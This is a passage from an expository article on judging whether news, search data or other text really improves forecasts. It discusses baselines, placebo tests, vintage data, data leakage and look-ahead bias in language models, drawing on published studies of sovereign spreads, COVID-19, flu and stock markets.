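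A fairer comparison lets each model use its best window. Adding the searches then cuts the median error from 0.094 to 0.067, or by 29 per cent. Preis and Moat don't give the MAEs, so readcan't make the same comparison for the MAE. The searches therefore seem to have been useful, but 52.7 per cent is a poor guide to how useful. In one respect, Preis and Moat made it harder for the searches to improve the forecast, by assuming that official figures always arrive after one week, although the delay could be two.

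### The latest value as a baseline

For a series that changes slowly, the least an analyst should try to beat is the persistence forecast. Suppose the series has a constant mean and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between one value and the next. Then

RMSE of the persistence forecast = √[2(1 − ρ)]

Always forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of 1, so persistence is better whenever ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.95, persistence has an RMSE of 0.32. Multiplying the latest deviation from the mean by ρ gives a slightly better forecast, with an RMSE of √(1 − ρ²).

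This matters for the sovereign-risk study because Ortiz and colleagues left the country's own latest spread out of their baseline. With only two global market series as inputs, the fifteen models had RMSEs between 0.92 and 1.09, about the same as a constant forecast. A model can hardly use those series to distinguish a crisis in Turkey from calm in Denmark on a given date, so almost any local variable might have improved the forecast.

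The smoothing that Ortiz and colleagues applied makes it possible to estimate how much the latest spread would have helped. The 28 daily weights are geometric, so each day has r times the weight of the day after it. With about 69 per cent of the weight on the latest week,

(1 − r⁷) / (1 − r²⁸) = 0.69

and r is about 0.85. (This value puts 91 per cent of the weight on the latest two weeks, which agrees with their description.) Let x be the raw spread and s the smoothed one. Apart from a tiny correction for the day that drops out of the window,

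s(tomorrow) = 0.85 × s(today) + 0.15 × x(tomorrow)

The forecaster therefore already knows most of tomorrow's target. Suppose the raw daily spreads are independent noise with constant variance, the worst case for forecasting. The smoothed series still has a day-to-day correlation of 0.85, because consecutive averages share most of their data. Forecasting 0.85 times the latest smoothed value gives an RMSE of √(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.53. Repeating the latest value gives 0.55.

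The best model in the study had an RMSE of 0.80 with news. Real spreads are far from pure noise, so using the latest value as the forecast should give an RMSE well below 0.53. If raw spreads had a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, the smoothed series would have a correlation of 0.99 and the RMSE of this forecast would be about 0.13.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows today's smoothed spread and that the standardised spread has a standard deviation near 1 in the test period. The second assumption isn't critical, since the RMSE in the pure-noise case would be 0.79 even with a standard deviation of 1.5.

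However, Ortiz and colleagues report in a footnote, without giving figures, that a simple autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own previous value, did worse than the markets-only models. The 28-day gap between their fitting and testing data may explain this. If the gap also prevented the autoregression from using the latest 28 days of spreads, it removed the overlap that makes the latest value so informative. A debt office would not face that restriction because it can look up today's spread.

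Comparing the best model for each information set lowers the RMSE gain to 13 per cent but leaves the MAE gain at 19 per cent (0.74 to 0.60), because the extremely randomised trees have the lowest MAE both with and without news. Both information sets still lack the latest spread, and a convincing test would add it to both. Without it, the gain is evidence that news helps to estimate a spread the forecaster hasn't seen, which is a different task from forecasting how today's spread will change. In the stock volatility study by Lis and colleagues, the baseline included past values of the target and news rarely helped, though this is only weak evidence of what might happen with spreads.

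### When news stands in for missing market data

Newspapers report prices as well as events. An article saying that a country's currency has fallen or its borrowing costs have risen describes in words what a market series would show more precisely. If the baseline lacks that series, news can act as a rough substitute for it, and the analyst will credit news with a gain that free price data would have provided.

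The sovereign-risk study offers some sign that news was repeating market prices. In the model Ortiz and colleagues chose for closer analysis, the most influential news indicators were interest-rate and economic sentiment, the two most likely to echo local market prices. Geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty had less influence on average, although they mattered more in emerging Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The ranking doesn't prove that news added nothing new, since an article about interest rates may also contain something traders have missed. Adding each country's bond yield, exchange rate and stock index to the baseline would test this directly.

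The same text improves a forecast less when the numbers already contain its information. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* by pairing artificial time series with short texts such as "decreasing trend". In one version, the trend changed before the forecast date, so the earlier values already showed it. In the other, it changed exactly at the forecast date, and only the text gave its direction. Text reduced the MSE by 5 per cent in the first version and by 41 per cent in the second. For sudden spikes, the reductions were 1 and 15 per cent.

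### Dividing the credit between overlapping sources

When two sources overlap, the gain from each depends on which the analyst adds first. Suppose an analyst fits four models and gets these errors:

| Information used | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 100 | 10.0 |
| Market data | 64 | 8.0 |
| News | 75 | 8.7 |
| Both | 60 | 7.7 |

Adding news first lowers the MSE by 25 per cent and the RMSE by 13 per cent. Adding it after market data lowers them by 4 and 3 per cent. Market data lower the MSE by 36 per cent if added first and by 15 per cent if added second. Two studies could therefore report very different gains from the same news without either making a mistake.

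Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing the proceeds of cooperation offers a way to share the credit. It averages each source's contribution over all possible orders:

news: (25 + 4) / 2 = 14.5

market data: (36 + 15) / 2 = 25.5

The two shares add up to 40, the total reduction in MSE. With n sources, the share of source i is

Σ [k!(n − k − 1)! / n!] × [MSE(S) − MSE(S and i)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other sources, and k is the number of sources in S. The analyst has to fit a model for every combination, so the eight series in the sovereign-risk study would require 256 versions of each model. Treating the six news indicators as one source would reduce this to eight.

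Grouping also avoids a common mistake. If two news indicators are nearly identical, removing either one barely changes the error, so an analyst who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters, even though removing both could make the forecast much worse.

The gain from using two sources together can exceed the sum of their separate gains. In the earlier example of a spread that occasionally jumps, news gave the direction of any jump but not whether one would happen, and lowered the MSE from 10 to 9. Suppose a market signal shows whether a jump is coming but not its direction. Alone, it doesn't lower the MSE, because the best forecast is still no change. With both sources, the MSE falls to zero. News therefore lowers the MSE by 1 if it is added first and by 10 if it is added after the market signal, and its Shapley share is the average of the two, 5.5.

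A buyer who already has one source needs to know how much another would add to it, not the other source's Shapley share, which is an average over the orders in which sources can be added. In the first example, a debt office that already has market data would gain 4 from buying news, whatever the Shapley share of news is. The Shapley share is still a fair way to describe how much each source contributed.

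Many studies instead use "Shapley values" to mean the importance of each input within a single fitted model. Ortiz and colleagues do this when they rank their indicators. The method splits each forecast into contributions from the inputs and averages the sizes of those contributions. This measures how far an input moves the forecasts, not whether it moves them closer to the outcomes, so an input that pushes the forecasts strongly in the wrong direction would rank high.

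Ortiz and colleagues found that the US yield and the VIX were the most important inputs in almost every region, yet the same type of model had an RMSE of 1.01 when it used only those two. They may be useful mainly in combination with news, but we can't establish that from the importance ranking. The ranking also isn't an out-of-sample result, because it comes from a model refitted to the full sample.

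### Keeping the models comparable

Adding a source of information often changes the model as well. Adding news, for example, may involve a language model to read it, extra layers to combine it with the numbers, and weeks of work to improve the whole system. If the baseline gets none of this work, the measured gain reflects the work as well as the news.

Using the same model class on both information sets, as Ortiz and colleagues did, removes much of the problem. An analyst who tries 100 settings for the augmented model should also try 100 for the baseline, and choose each model's settings using data from before the test period. The baseline should be tuned separately rather than given the augmented model's settings, because a model with two inputs may need different settings from one with eight.

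DualCast, a system for forecasting prices, shows how far these choices can change the apparent value of news. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DualCast*, built it on a language model with eight billion parameters. The system makes a fast forecast from past prices, then reads the news and revises it. They trained the reviser first on examples of revisions and then by rewarding it for improving on the fast forecast. The measure is the mean absolute percentage error, and these are the results for the longest horizon, 64 trading days for shares and 64 weeks for gasoline:

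| Market | Gain over the fast forecast | Gain over the best price-only competitor | Gain over the same reviser without news |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 36% | 12% | 0.8% |
| Chinese shares | 49% | 3% | 2.7% |
| US gasoline | 46% | 2% | 1.6% |

The first column combines the effects of news, extra training and a weak starting point. On US shares, the fast forecast had an error of 15.26 per cent, while the price-only model Chronos-2 had 11.12 per cent without any training on the dataset. The last column comes closest to measuring the effect of the news alone. Zhao and colleagues included that test because the extra training could lower the error by itself. They ran it on a different selection of dates, so the columns aren't exactly comparable, but the change of dates is unlikely to explain the difference between 36 and 0.8 per cent.

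News lowered the error in eight of the nine combinations of market and horizon, so it may have had a small real effect. But even the last column could overstate that effect, because a reviser trained with news may perform poorly without it. A reviser trained without news from the start might have done better.

A model can also benefit from text that contains no new information. *Unlocking the Value of Text* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a series' own statistics, such as its mean, into sentences and gives them to the forecasting model. A separate branch uses a language model to read outside text such as news. On a dataset called Social Good, the numbers-only version had an MSE of 0.944. Adding the sentences about the series lowered it to 0.876, and adding outside text lowered it further to 0.804. About half of the total gain therefore came from restating what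 the model already had. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.841 instead of 0.876, which would raise that share to about three quarters.

### Choosing a placebo

A placebo test replaces the new information with random or mismatched data and keeps the model and its tuning the same. If the gain remains, the content of the information did not cause it. In a forest of randomised trees, for instance, extra columns change how the trees split, so even uninformative columns can affect the error.

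The placebo should resemble the real input in everything except its connection to the outcome. Independent random numbers are a poor placebo for a slow-moving news index, because a model may treat smooth and jumpy inputs very differently. For the sovereign-risk study, the same indicators from several years earlier or another country's news would be better. Another country's news would still reflect global events, so it would test only whether local coverage matters.

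In *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) show two ways a placebo can fail. They created a wave with occasional flat stretches and wrote short texts about what would happen next. A random forest had an MSE of 0.216 without text, 0.089 with correct text and 0.233 with irrelevant text, so irrelevant text made the forecast slightly worse. False information is not a placebo, because a model can learn to reverse a consistent error. Text that mostly stated the opposite of the truth lowered the MSE from 0.216 to 0.179.

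They also moved correct texts to nearby dates. Averaged over several models, the MSE was 0.100 with the right dates, 0.314 when the texts were typically about 4 steps off, and 0.280 when they were about 16 steps off. A text from a nearby date still sounds plausible, which may make it more misleading than one from far away. Using these misdated texts as the placebo would make the real texts seem more useful than they are.

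### What happens when researchers replace the text

The clearest success for real text comes from weather forecasts. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Fidel-TS*, tested a model that reads scheduled weather forecasts for the period it has to predict. They then replaced each text with one from a random date, or removed the text altogether. The table gives the MSE, with the best of eight numbers-only models for comparison:

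| Target and horizon | Real text | Random text | No text | Best numbers-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power in Calgary, 1 day | 0.109 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Solar power in Calgary, 1 week | 0.159 | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.186 |
| German renewable energy, 1 day | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| German renewable energy, 1 week | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Atmospheric data from Jena, 1 day | 0.333 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
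| Atmospheric data from Jena, 1 week | 0.451 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.540 |

Random text was about as good as no text in most rows, and real text was far better than either. This makes sense, because a weather forecast can show that clouds will arrive on Thursday, which past solar output can't.

The size of the gain still depends on the baseline. For Calgary at one week, real text lowered the MSE by 40 per cent compared with the same model without text, but by only 15 per cent compared with the best numbers-only model. For Jena at one day, the reductions were 30 and 6 per cent. A model designed around text can forecast poorly without it, which makes the text-free version a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues also ran the replacement test only on datasets where the model had done well. On data from California's electricity grid, the model's MSE was 12 to 19 per cent higher than that of the best numbers-only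 model, even with real text.

Beating random text proves little if the random text itself makes the forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the outside text in their system with random text on two datasets. On US gasoline prices, real text gave an MSE 27.5 per cent lower and an MAE 14.3 per cent lower than random text. On the Social Good dataset, the reductions were 12.8 and 16.0 per cent. But on gasoline prices, the full system's MSE was only 11 per cent lower than that of the numbers-only version (0.222 against 0.250). These figures imply an MSE of about 0.31 with random text, which is considerably worse than with no text. Analysts need to compare real text with random text to test whether the content matters, and with no text to test whether using it is worthwhile.

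The results of Andrews and Mengaldo on real data are much less favourable to text. They combined nine forecasting models with ten methods of adding text, and tried each combination with the original text, the same texts on the wrong dates, and texts about an unrelated subject. The table gives the median reduction in MSE compared with using no text, so a negative number means that text made the forecast worse:

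| Dataset | Original text | Wrong dates | Unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Share prices | −0.6% | −5.1% | −4.8% |
| Social Good | −1.3% | −0.7% | −2.6% |
| Traffic | −1.8% | −8.1% | −8.2% |
| Agriculture | −2.5% | −1.2% | −1.7% |
| Public health | −5.1% | −5.2% | −4.3% |
| Energy | −6.7% | −7.8% | −7.0% |

The original text helped only on the climate dataset, where the gain was 1.9 per cent, and texts about an unrelated subject achieved about three quarters of that gain. Without placebos, researchers might have credited the whole gain to the content of the climate reports. The middle half of the results for the original text ranged from −1.0 to 4.7 per cent, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

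For traffic and share prices, the original text worsened the forecasts much less than either placebo did. It probably contained some useful information, but too little to offset the errors introduced by adding text to the model. Similarly, the Clark–West test can find predictive content in information that makes forecasts less accurate.

The medians cover many ways of adding text, including some that work badly, so they don't rule out gains from a well-designed system. Wang and colleagues forecast gasoline prices more accurately with text, and those prices come from the same collection as the Energy dataset here.

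### Why text helps weak models most

Zhang and colleagues compared models with and without text on 14 real datasets in areas such as health, energy and retail fashion. Numbers-only models had the lowest MSE on six datasets and the lowest MAE on seven. Among seven time series models, those with the highest errors without text tended to gain the most from adding it. The same pattern held among language models that forecast directly from a prompt.

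The averages over the 14 datasets show how little was left for a strong model to gain:

| Time series model | MSE without text | MSE with text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 0.538 | 2.4% |
| DLinear | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.9% |
| Chronos | 0.466 | 0.471 | −1.1% |

Without text, Chronos was the most accurate of the three. It was also the only one that text made worse on average, but that change could be due to chance (p = 0.42).

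Zhang and colleagues suggest that text compensates for a weak model's failure to find patterns in the numbers. That is plausible, but part of the relationship between weak baselines and large gains may come from how the gain is calculated. The gain is measured relative to the baseline's error, so a baseline that happens to do badly in the test period will look both weak and easy to improve. Ranking the baselines on one period and measuring their gains on another would remove this effect.

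## Would the information have been available in time?

A gain is meaningful only if the forecaster could have had the added information when making the forecast. Historical tests often break this rule by accident, because agencies, hospitals and news sites complete and correct their data over time, and analysts download the later version.

How later knowledge affects the measured gain depends on which model it helps. If it enters only through the added information, the measured gain will usually be too large. If it also helps the baseline, the measured gain can be too large or too small. For instance, revised data might lower the baseline's error by 4 per cent and the augmented model's by 10 per cent. A true gain of 3 per cent would then appear as 9 per cent.

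### Revised and delayed data

The remedy for revisions is to use vintage data, meaning the data as they stood on the forecast date. For a forecast dated 28 September, the analyst fits both models using only what had been published by that day, in the version available then. This requires an archive of old versions, which many data providers don't keep. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures.

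The analyst also has to decide which version of the outcome to forecast. A health department may want the final figure because it is closer to the truth, while a bond trader may want the first release because prices react to it.

### Five indicators of COVID-19

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, ran an unusually careful test with vintage data. They forecast the number of new daily cases per 100,000 people, averaged over a week, in 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of US counties served by the same hospitals. The baseline was an autoregression that used a region's current case rate and its rates one and two weeks earlier to forecast 7 to 21 days ahead. Each augmented model added the same three values of one indicator:

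- the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, from insurance claims held by the company Change Healthcare
- the share of visits with confirmed COVID-19, from the same claims
- the share of visits for COVID-like symptoms, from other health systems' claims
- the share of people who knew someone ill in their community, from a survey run with Facebook
- the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste

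For each forecast date from 9 June to 31 December 2020, McDonald and colleagues refitted the models on the latest 21 days of data from all regions. Each fit had 6,426 observations for at most six predictors, so noise in the coefficients was probably a minor problem, even though neighbouring regions and days are far from independent.

The claims data took three to five days to arrive and then kept changing for weeks as late claims came in. Survey results took two days and rarely changed. Official case counts took one day, but their revisions were erratic. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a false spike stayed in the case data until a correction on 19 October, which also altered the earlier values.

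Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles instead of a single number. The weighted interval score (WIS) extends absolute error to such forecasts. Let m be the median forecast, and let l and u be the ends of an interval that should miss the outcome Y with probability α. Then

WIS = |Y − m| + Σ [α(u − l) + 2 × distance from Y to the interval]

where the sum covers the 50, 80 and 95 per cent intervals (α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05). The distance is zero when Y is inside the interval. A forecaster therefore loses points for wide intervals and for intervals that miss, and a forecast with only a median scores its absolute error. As an example with just the 80 per cent interval, take a median of 20 cases and an interval from 12 to 30. An outcome of 26 scores 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 9.6, while an outcome of 35 scores 15 + 3.6 + 2 × 5 = 28.6. McDonald and colleagues trained the models on the same loss, which avoids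 a mismatch between training and evaluation.

Four of the five indicators lowered the average WIS. The fifth, Change Healthcare's symptom measure, did about as well as the autoregression alone. The best models beat a persistence forecast by about 20 per cent at short horizons and about 10 per cent at three weeks. The autoregression accounts for part of that improvement, so the indicators' own gains were smaller. McDonald and colleagues describe those gains as modest.

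They then repeated the exercise with final data, and the scores looked up to 10 per cent better, a large distortion when the true gains are modest. Using final data also changed the ranking. The two symptom measures performed almost equally well on final data, but on vintage data the one from other health systems was better because its revisions were smaller, so an analyst who used final data might have bought the wrong one.

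Replacing each indicator with random draws from its own history removed essentially all of the gain, so the gain did not come just from adding more inputs to the model. The indicators were less clearly useful for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest this is because case rates are less noisy at the state level, which makes the autoregression harder to improve on.

The gains were also concentrated in periods when cases were flat or falling, whereas a health department most needs a warning before they rise. In rising periods, when cases increased by at least 25 per cent in a week, only the Google model beat the autoregression on average. It had an advantage, because McDonald and colleagues used final Google values with no delay. A forecaster could not have had those values in time, since Google did not start publishing the series until September 2020 and it arrived at least a week late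 for the rest of that year. The researchers argue that the delay was avoidable and that there was no reason for the values to change.

### When the gain is a head start

A publication delay can also create a genuine gain. Google Flu Trends estimated the rate of flu-like illness from search activity until 2015, and became notorious for greatly overestimating it in the 2012–13 season. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that earlier studies were unfair to judge Google's estimates against final official figures, because officials at the time had only a first release, based on incomplete reports and published six days after the week ended.

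Kandula and Shaman used an archive of first releases and found that these also contained errors, though smaller than Google's. Excluding 2012–13, the MSE was 0.143 for the first releases and 0.364 for Google. A random forest trained on recent official and Google figures corrected much of Google's error, cutting the MSE by 44 per cent over the four normal seasons and from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13.

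In Kandula and Shaman's tables, the first official releases had a lower MSE than the corrected estimates in four of the five seasons. This suggests that the first releases were more accurate, although Kandula and Shaman write that the corrected estimates were. The advantage of the searches was that they were available a week earlier.

To test whether this helped, they forecast flu one to four weeks ahead for the whole country and ten regions. The baseline used the official figures available at the time. The augmented model also used the corrected Google estimate for the week that officials had not yet reported. The last column compares the reduction in MSE with what the baseline would gain by forecasting from one week closer:

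| Horizon | MSE, official data | MSE, with searches | MSE gain | Share of the benefit of a real extra week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.327 | 0.294 | 10% | |
| 2 weeks | 0.611 | 0.459 | 25% | 54% |
| 3 weeks | 0.907 | 0.700 | 23% | 70% |
| 4 weeks | 1.199 | 0.968 | 19% | 79% |

If the official figure arrived a week sooner, a two-week forecast would become a one-week forecast, and its MSE would fall from 0.611 to about 0.327. Adding the search data lowered it to 0.459, a little over half of that reduction. Over all horizons, the MSE fell by 20 per cent and the RMSE by 11 per cent, although the MSE rose in two of the ten regions. A test that ignored the reporting delay would have missed most of this gain, because the baseline would already have included the missing week's figure.

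### Time stamps, scaling, windows and keywords

News can leak the outcome when an analyst matches it to prices by calendar date. An article published at 6 p.m. may report that afternoon's market fall, and will then seem to predict the fall it describes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses the 4 p.m. close of the US stock market as the cutoff. It uses a headline from 3 p.m. on Monday to predict Tuesday's return, but treats one from 5 p.m. as Tuesday's news and uses it to predict Wednesday's return. This is cautious because it ignores the market's first reaction to news published after the close. Publication times can also be wrong, because websites update articles without changing the date. The time when a database first collected the article is safer.

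Scaling is a less obvious source of leakage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that normalising or smoothing a whole series before splitting it into training and test data lets later values affect earlier ones. If a spread averages 100 basis points before the forecast date and 200 over an equally long period afterwards, its full-sample mean is 150. A model that forecasts "average" on the scaled data is therefore forecasting 150 basis points, while a forecaster at the time would have said 100.

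Scaling a variable by its full-sample mean and standard deviation doesn't change the forecasts from a least-squares regression for one country, because the coefficients adjust. It matters when one model covers many countries, because it may give the model information about each country's future level. Ortiz and colleagues appear to have scaled this way in the sovereign-risk study. That would have helped the models both with and without news, so it could have raised or lowered the measured gain from news. Their 28-day smoothing uses only past data, so it doesn't add future information, whereas a centred average would mix Thursday's news into Wednesday's value. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation at each forecast date from past data alone would avoid the scaling problem.

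Many models learn from windows, each of which pairs a stretch of past values with the value that follows. If an analyst builds the windows before splitting the data, some training windows will contain test values. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 days of temperatures with one type of neural network. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest, building the windows first made the RMSE look up to 20.5 per cent lower (2.30 instead of 2.89). With a single split between earlier and later data, the difference was typically below 5 per cent. Only a couple of dozen windows per fold could have crossed a boundary, so the larger figure may have other causes as well. Cross-validation of this kind also trains the model on data from after the test period, even when no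 training window contains test values.

An exclusion buffer removes training examples whose outcomes extend past the forecast date, such as a four-week average whose final week has not happened yet. It should apply only to the examples used to fit the model, not to the latest known values that a real forecaster would use as inputs.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of keywords. Google Flu Trends began with 45 search terms that had tracked flu closely in the past. This was legitimate for its live estimates, because Google chose the terms before it published those estimates. But Google also published estimates for past seasons from its revised models, and a test using those would benefit from knowledge gained later. Keywords chosen in hindsight can also look useful by chance. Among 1,000 keywords unrelated to the target, the best will have a correlation of about 0.32 with it over 100 independent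 weeks, enough to lower the RMSE in those weeks by about 5 per cent. The analyst should therefore choose keywords using only data from before the test period.

### Language models trained on the future

Analysts increasingly use language models to score news or make the forecast directly. A model trained in 2024 may have learned from its training text how the events of 2021 turned out, so its rating of a 2021 headline can reflect information that wasn't available at the time. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. It is a particular problem in a with-and-without test because usually only the augmented model uses the language model, so the test counts all the accuracy gained from the bias as improvement from the extra information.

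Even a faint memory of the outcome can produce a sizeable gain. If it moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards the true outcome, the RMSE falls by 10 per cent and the MSE by 19 per cent. If it moves them halfway, the MSE falls by 75 per cent.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic statistics and told them to use no other knowledge from after a certain date, such as May 2002. They then changed only the date on which the model was supposedly forecasting, from the true one to one far in the future. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same forecasts for both dates, but none of the models they tested passed. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy the models gained from later knowledge, and passing it wouldn't prove that a model was free of the bias.

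A date limit on web searches is unreliable too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and found prominent pages about US politics, even though the date became famous only in 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

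### How large is the bias?

Gao and colleagues measured memorization in Llama-3.3-70B by giving it only a company's name, stock ticker and a date, and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day. "Unknown" was an allowed answer. The model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a rise for Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan.

They then checked whether the model's headline ratings predicted returns better when its recall was stronger. A rating one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. An increase of one standard deviation in recall added 0.067 points to this effect, or about 32 per cent. When the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls, recall added about 12 per cent.

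Neither effect was significant for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023. This check is fairly weak, because recall in 2024 was below 0.0001 for every headline, which left almost no variation to test. Strong recall may also be a sign of dramatic news, and dramatic headlines might predict returns better even if the model didn't recall them.

Another approach is to train models only on text up to a given date, as *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) did with ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks later versions by asking who won presidential elections held after their training data ended. The 1999 version got all five wrong, which suggests it had not seen later text. This is not conclusive, because small models also make mistakes about elections that are in their training data.

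Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and had them rate about 61,000 headlines. When each headline went to a model trained only up to the previous year, a rating one standard deviation higher predicted a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 33.0 basis points, or 17 per cent more. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the ratings, which is its return relative to its volatility, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. The "premium" of 26.4 basis points that Yan and colleagues emphasise is the return associated with the difference between the two models' ratings, not the increase in predictive power.

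Evidence from economic forecasting is less clear. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used language models to read US Federal Reserve statements and minutes, then added the readings to estimates of current-quarter GDP growth. They used vintage data and made 150 estimates for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024.

The modern models had retained information about past growth from their training. Given only the name of a quarter, they scored a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a low-growth one 66 to 83 per cent of the time. The comparison model, which for each document was trained only on text from earlier years, did so 48 per cent of the time. Some models that could not have been trained on most of the outcomes still reached 64 per cent, apparently by associating certain dates and eras with growth, so 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark for detecting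 memory.

Yet this memory made little measurable difference to the GDP estimates. The models whose training text could include the outcomes had RMSEs between 0.9 per cent higher and 3.4 per cent lower than the comparison model, which was limited to earlier text. The test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the model. Without 2021, all eight models did worse than the comparison model. The underlying GDP model was also weak, with an RMSE of 1.913 against 1.890 for a running average of past growth.

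The share-price and GDP results may both be right. Yan and colleagues had 61,000 headlines, while Arunkumar and colleagues had 50 quarters and used the language model's reading as just one input. A model's memory can also make results worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding company names improved trading results even within the period covered by the model's training data. But an analyst whose news indicator lowers the RMSE by 5 per cent can take little reassurance from a study that doesn't detect the bias, since a bias of 3.4 per cent would account for most of that gain.

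### Testing around the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a common check, comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, can't measure the bias from leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A model's training data is more informative about the world just after its cutoff than a year later, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern as leakage.

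To measure leakage directly, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on matching documents, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single such document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. (The Bridgewater system and the prediction market it competed with differed by only 0.015.)

For models already in use, they look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff, reasoning that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. They found a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when they compared it with forecasts that related models had made in real time. Tests of five models against a matched control found no significant leakage, but could have missed effects smaller than 0.046 to 0.098. Published cutoffs are also imprecise. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing only on events after a model's release, or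 at least leaving a few months after the stated cutoff.

### Forecasts registered in advance

The surest way to keep the outcome out of a forecast is to record the forecast before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this for electricity demand, generation and prices. At a scheduled time, participants receive the latest data and must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, which may be within 15 minutes. The platform rejects late entries and scores the rest once the outcomes are known. It also archives the data available at that time, so researchers can later check what information each model had.

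One reason for the platform is that numerical forecasting models now have the same problem as language models. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a model trained on a huge collection of series can learn about a shock from one series and use it to "forecast" another. Removing the test series from the training data doesn't solve this, because other series can reflect the same shock. Financial series from different countries, for example, all reflect the COVID-19 pandemic.

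The analyst has to register forecasts before anyone can know the outcome, which can be before the date the outcome applies to. European electricity auctions set the next day's prices around noon. To test added information, the analyst has to register two forecasts, one with the information and one without, and report every such pair. Otherwise the analyst could register 100 versions and publish only the one that did best by chance.

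With those precautions, registered forecasts can settle whether a system works, even if its developer won't disclose the training data. They can also settle whether its data arrive on time. A backtest can't fully establish either, and it can't prove that the analyst chose the keywords and settings without knowing what happened next.

The drawback is that enough data can take years to collect. Fifty quarters of GDP take twelve and a half years, and 50 were too few for Arunkumar and colleagues to detect a gain of 5 per cent. Hourly electricity data accumulate much faster, but a few months of them may not include a crisis. Analysts will still need backtests for rare events and quarterly statistics, preferably with vintage data and a language model whose training text ends before the test period begins.

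## How large are the gains that studies have found?

Adding a source to a reasonably strong baseline has mostly left the MAE or RMSE between 5 per cent worse and 12 per cent better. Gains above 20 per cent occur, usually where the baseline is weak or has very little data to learn from.

Five recent studies allow a direct comparison because each ran the same kind of model with and without the added source. Three are about disease. Miller, Preis and colleagues (2022) estimated the current week's cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in Rio de Janeiro in *Faster indicators of chikungunya incidence using Google searches*. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether case counts help to forecast hospital admissions in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) forecast flu admissions in US states in *Flusion*.

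The other two are about markets. Kong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Narrative Semantics for Financial Volatility Forecasting*, added news articles to a model of share price volatility, and Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser (2026), in *Not All News Is Equal*, added the tone of headlines to forecasts of aluminium prices. Dividing the published errors gives these gains, where a negative number means that the added source made the forecasts worse:

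| Study | Target and horizon | Baseline information | Added source | Test period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Chikungunya cases, current week | Reported cases, corrected for delays | Google searches | 2016–2019 | MAE 11.1% |
| Reich and colleagues | COVID-19 admissions in California, 1–28 days | Past admissions | Case counts | 2021–2022 | MAE −5.2% to 1.7% |
| Reich and colleagues | The same in Massachusetts | Past admissions | Case counts | 2021–2022 | MAE −2.7% to 7.6% |
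| Ray and colleagues | Flu admissions, 0–3 weeks | Past admissions | Earlier seasons from two older flu series | 2023–2024 | MAE 27.3% |
| Kong and colleagues | Volatility of seven US stocks, 1 day | Past volatility, prices, trading volume, VIX | News text | 2021–2023 | MAPE 0.5% to 9.3% |
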